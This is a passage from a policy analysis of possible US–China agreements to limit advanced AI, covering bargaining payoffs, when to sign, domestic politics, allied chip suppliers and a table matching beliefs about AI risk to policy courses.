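Gan's payoffs can illustrate both effects. Suppose a race carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and both governments expect to end it with half of the strategic control. Both would then accept a deal that gave the United States anything from 25% to 75% of control. If the American lead grew until both expected the United States to win 80%, Beijing would accept any terms, but Washington would demand at least 52% and so reject an equal split. A larger lead can therefore make a deal like Plan A impossible while making one that favours the United States easier to reach.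 However, Beijing wants equal standing, so it may refuse such a deal on principle.

A larger lead can also make the race safer by giving American companies more time for precautions, but a safer race leaves both governments with less to gain from an agreement. If the precautions cut the chance of catastrophe in a race from 20% to 10%, Washington would insist on at least 0.63, and even Beijing would no longer accept every deal.

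McGuire's plan would therefore work best under a president who decided in advance to trade the lead away once it was large enough, but no American leader has said they would do this.

### Sign early or late

Each year of delay makes an agreement harder to check because China makes more of its own chips, and it may also leave Washington less time to respond to cheating. Delay also raises the stakes, because if both governments believed superintelligence was a few months away, they would be negotiating over who controlled it, probably with much of the important work already secret.

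Waiting also has advantages. Washington may have more leverage after another year of tighter controls, and engineers would have more time to test the devices a strict treaty would rely on.

The remaining argument for waiting is that a shock could push both governments to negotiate, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did with Washington and Moscow. McGuire, who makes the comparison, calls waiting for one a gamble on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus". The Hugging Face hack was a small test of the idea. It helped persuade the head of Anthropic to call for a slowdown, but neither government agreed to one. A larger accident might do more, or it might lead each side to blame the other. Its aftermath would also be a bad time to start designing inspections.

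A rough calculation shows what waiting has to achieve. It uses Gan's illustrative values but is not Gan's own. Suppose Washington could sign now for half of strategic control, a deal worth 2.5 on Gan's scale, or hold out a year for a larger share. If the deal fell through in the meantime, Washington would be left with a race worth 1.72, which assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe and an American share of 0.8. The year of waiting might carry some danger of its own. The table shows the largest chance of losing the deal that Washington could accept and still do better on average by waiting:

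| Chance of catastrophe during the wait | American share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | American share rises from 0.5 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 48% |
| 5% | 20% | 39% |
| 10% | 7% | 29% |

Waiting makes sense for someone who sees little danger in the coming year and expects much better terms. If the year is dangerous and waiting is likely to gain little, Washington should take the deal it can get. Beijing isn't offering an equal split or any other strict limit, so Washington is mostly choosing when to prepare.

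Washington has little reason to delay preparing to enforce a limit on AI. Marsh proposes starting with a register of AI chips, which American intelligence agencies could begin without China's help. The government would also pay for equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, test it at small American sites and train a few thousand people to install and audit it. A first agreement would cover only openness about AI progress and checks on each other's large data centres. The Institute for Progress also proposes that the two governments use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities. These steps would shorten the time between deciding on a limit and being able to enforce it, without committing Washington to one.

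Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. These dates are good deadlines for making the incident channel work, but far too soon for anything that needs inspectors.

### Trump, Congress and the companies

Trump is the most obvious obstacle to a strict deal. In September he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Later that week he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called advanced chips the "crown jewels of American technology" and said they weren't part of the talks (ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very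 Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*).

Trump sounded more flexible after Shenzhen. Frudd reports that he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. Trump might accept a deal that he could present as his own victory and that left American companies free to grow. When Trump rejected the slowdown in September, Altman pointed out that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

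According to Mowshowitz, the three export control bills in Congress's defence act are the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Amodei supports all three. If they become law, a president may no longer be able to offer Beijing chips or tools just by changing a Commerce Department rule. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Supporters of that bill would presumably welcome a treaty that also stopped China, but be less interested in one that let AI advance under a rising ceiling.

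A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, as Obama did over Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018. Chinese leaders will remember that withdrawal if Washington asks them for concessions they can't reverse. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Plan A has a president propose its deal that year, so the proposal would probably come from his successor.

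Congress is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares American political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The companies are not united against limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's call in September. That month six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

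Actual limits would meet more resistance. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI start-up, who fears that the largest companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Google, whose AI chief had supported pacing, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Marsh expects companies to lobby hard against any plan that unplugs chips, because they earn most of their money by running models for customers. A limit that stopped training but let them keep selling existing models would have a better chance.

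### Allies in the chip supply chain

Neither pressure nor a deal will work if the United States acts alone, because so much of the chip supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. McGuire's strategy would require these countries to give up more sales to China. A deal with limits would require TSMC's and Samsung's records, and perhaps auditors in their factories.

Washington can force some cooperation through its claim to control foreign goods made with American technology. But the Dutch still let ASML sell older chipmaking machines to some Chinese companies, and a government whose companies lose business for the sake of an American strategy will want a say in it. If Washington pressed its allies to cut off China and then used those controls to bargain with Beijing, allied companies would have lost sales for a deal their governments didn't negotiate.

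Taiwan has a further reason to worry, because at the September summit where the two presidents discussed AI, Xi also asked the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence. An American president eager enough for an AI agreement might be tempted to make concessions on Taiwan in return. Washington would do well to consult all four governments before offering Beijing anything involving chips, even though that would add months to the talks.

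### Which beliefs favour which course

The courses can be combined. Amodei wants domestic limits as well as tighter controls, and Sheehan's exchanges could continue under any of the courses. When the courses compete for the same chips or political effort, the choice depends mainly on how near superintelligence is, how long safety work will take and whether Beijing would keep a deal.

| Belief | Course it favours | What could go wrong |
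|---|---|---|
| AI progress will level off well short of superintelligence | Looser chip sales (Brookings) | AI keeps accelerating, and Washington can't take the chips back |
| Accidents and misuse are real dangers, but neither country will accept limits | Separate safety work with regular contact (Sheehan) | The race continues at full speed |
| China will bargain seriously only when it no longer expects to catch up | Maximum pressure, then a deal (McGuire, Anthropic) | China builds its own chips sooner, or Washington loses interest in a deal |
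| A year or two of extra safety work would be enough, and the lead can cover it | Domestic pacing with tight export controls (Amodei) | China uses up the lead, or its own programme causes the disaster |
| The danger is severe, and Beijing would break any agreement | Plan B: build a lead and spend it on safety | Sabotage leads to war, or the lead runs out too soon |
| Safety will take many years, and Beijing would keep a deal it knew Washington could check | Declarations and verification work now, binding limits as soon as inspectors can check them | AI advances faster than the inspection tools |
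| Superintelligence is close and would probably be fatal | A halt as soon as both governments would sign one, even with imperfect checks | A hidden programme continues, or the world gives up great benefits for a danger that was smaller than it seemed |
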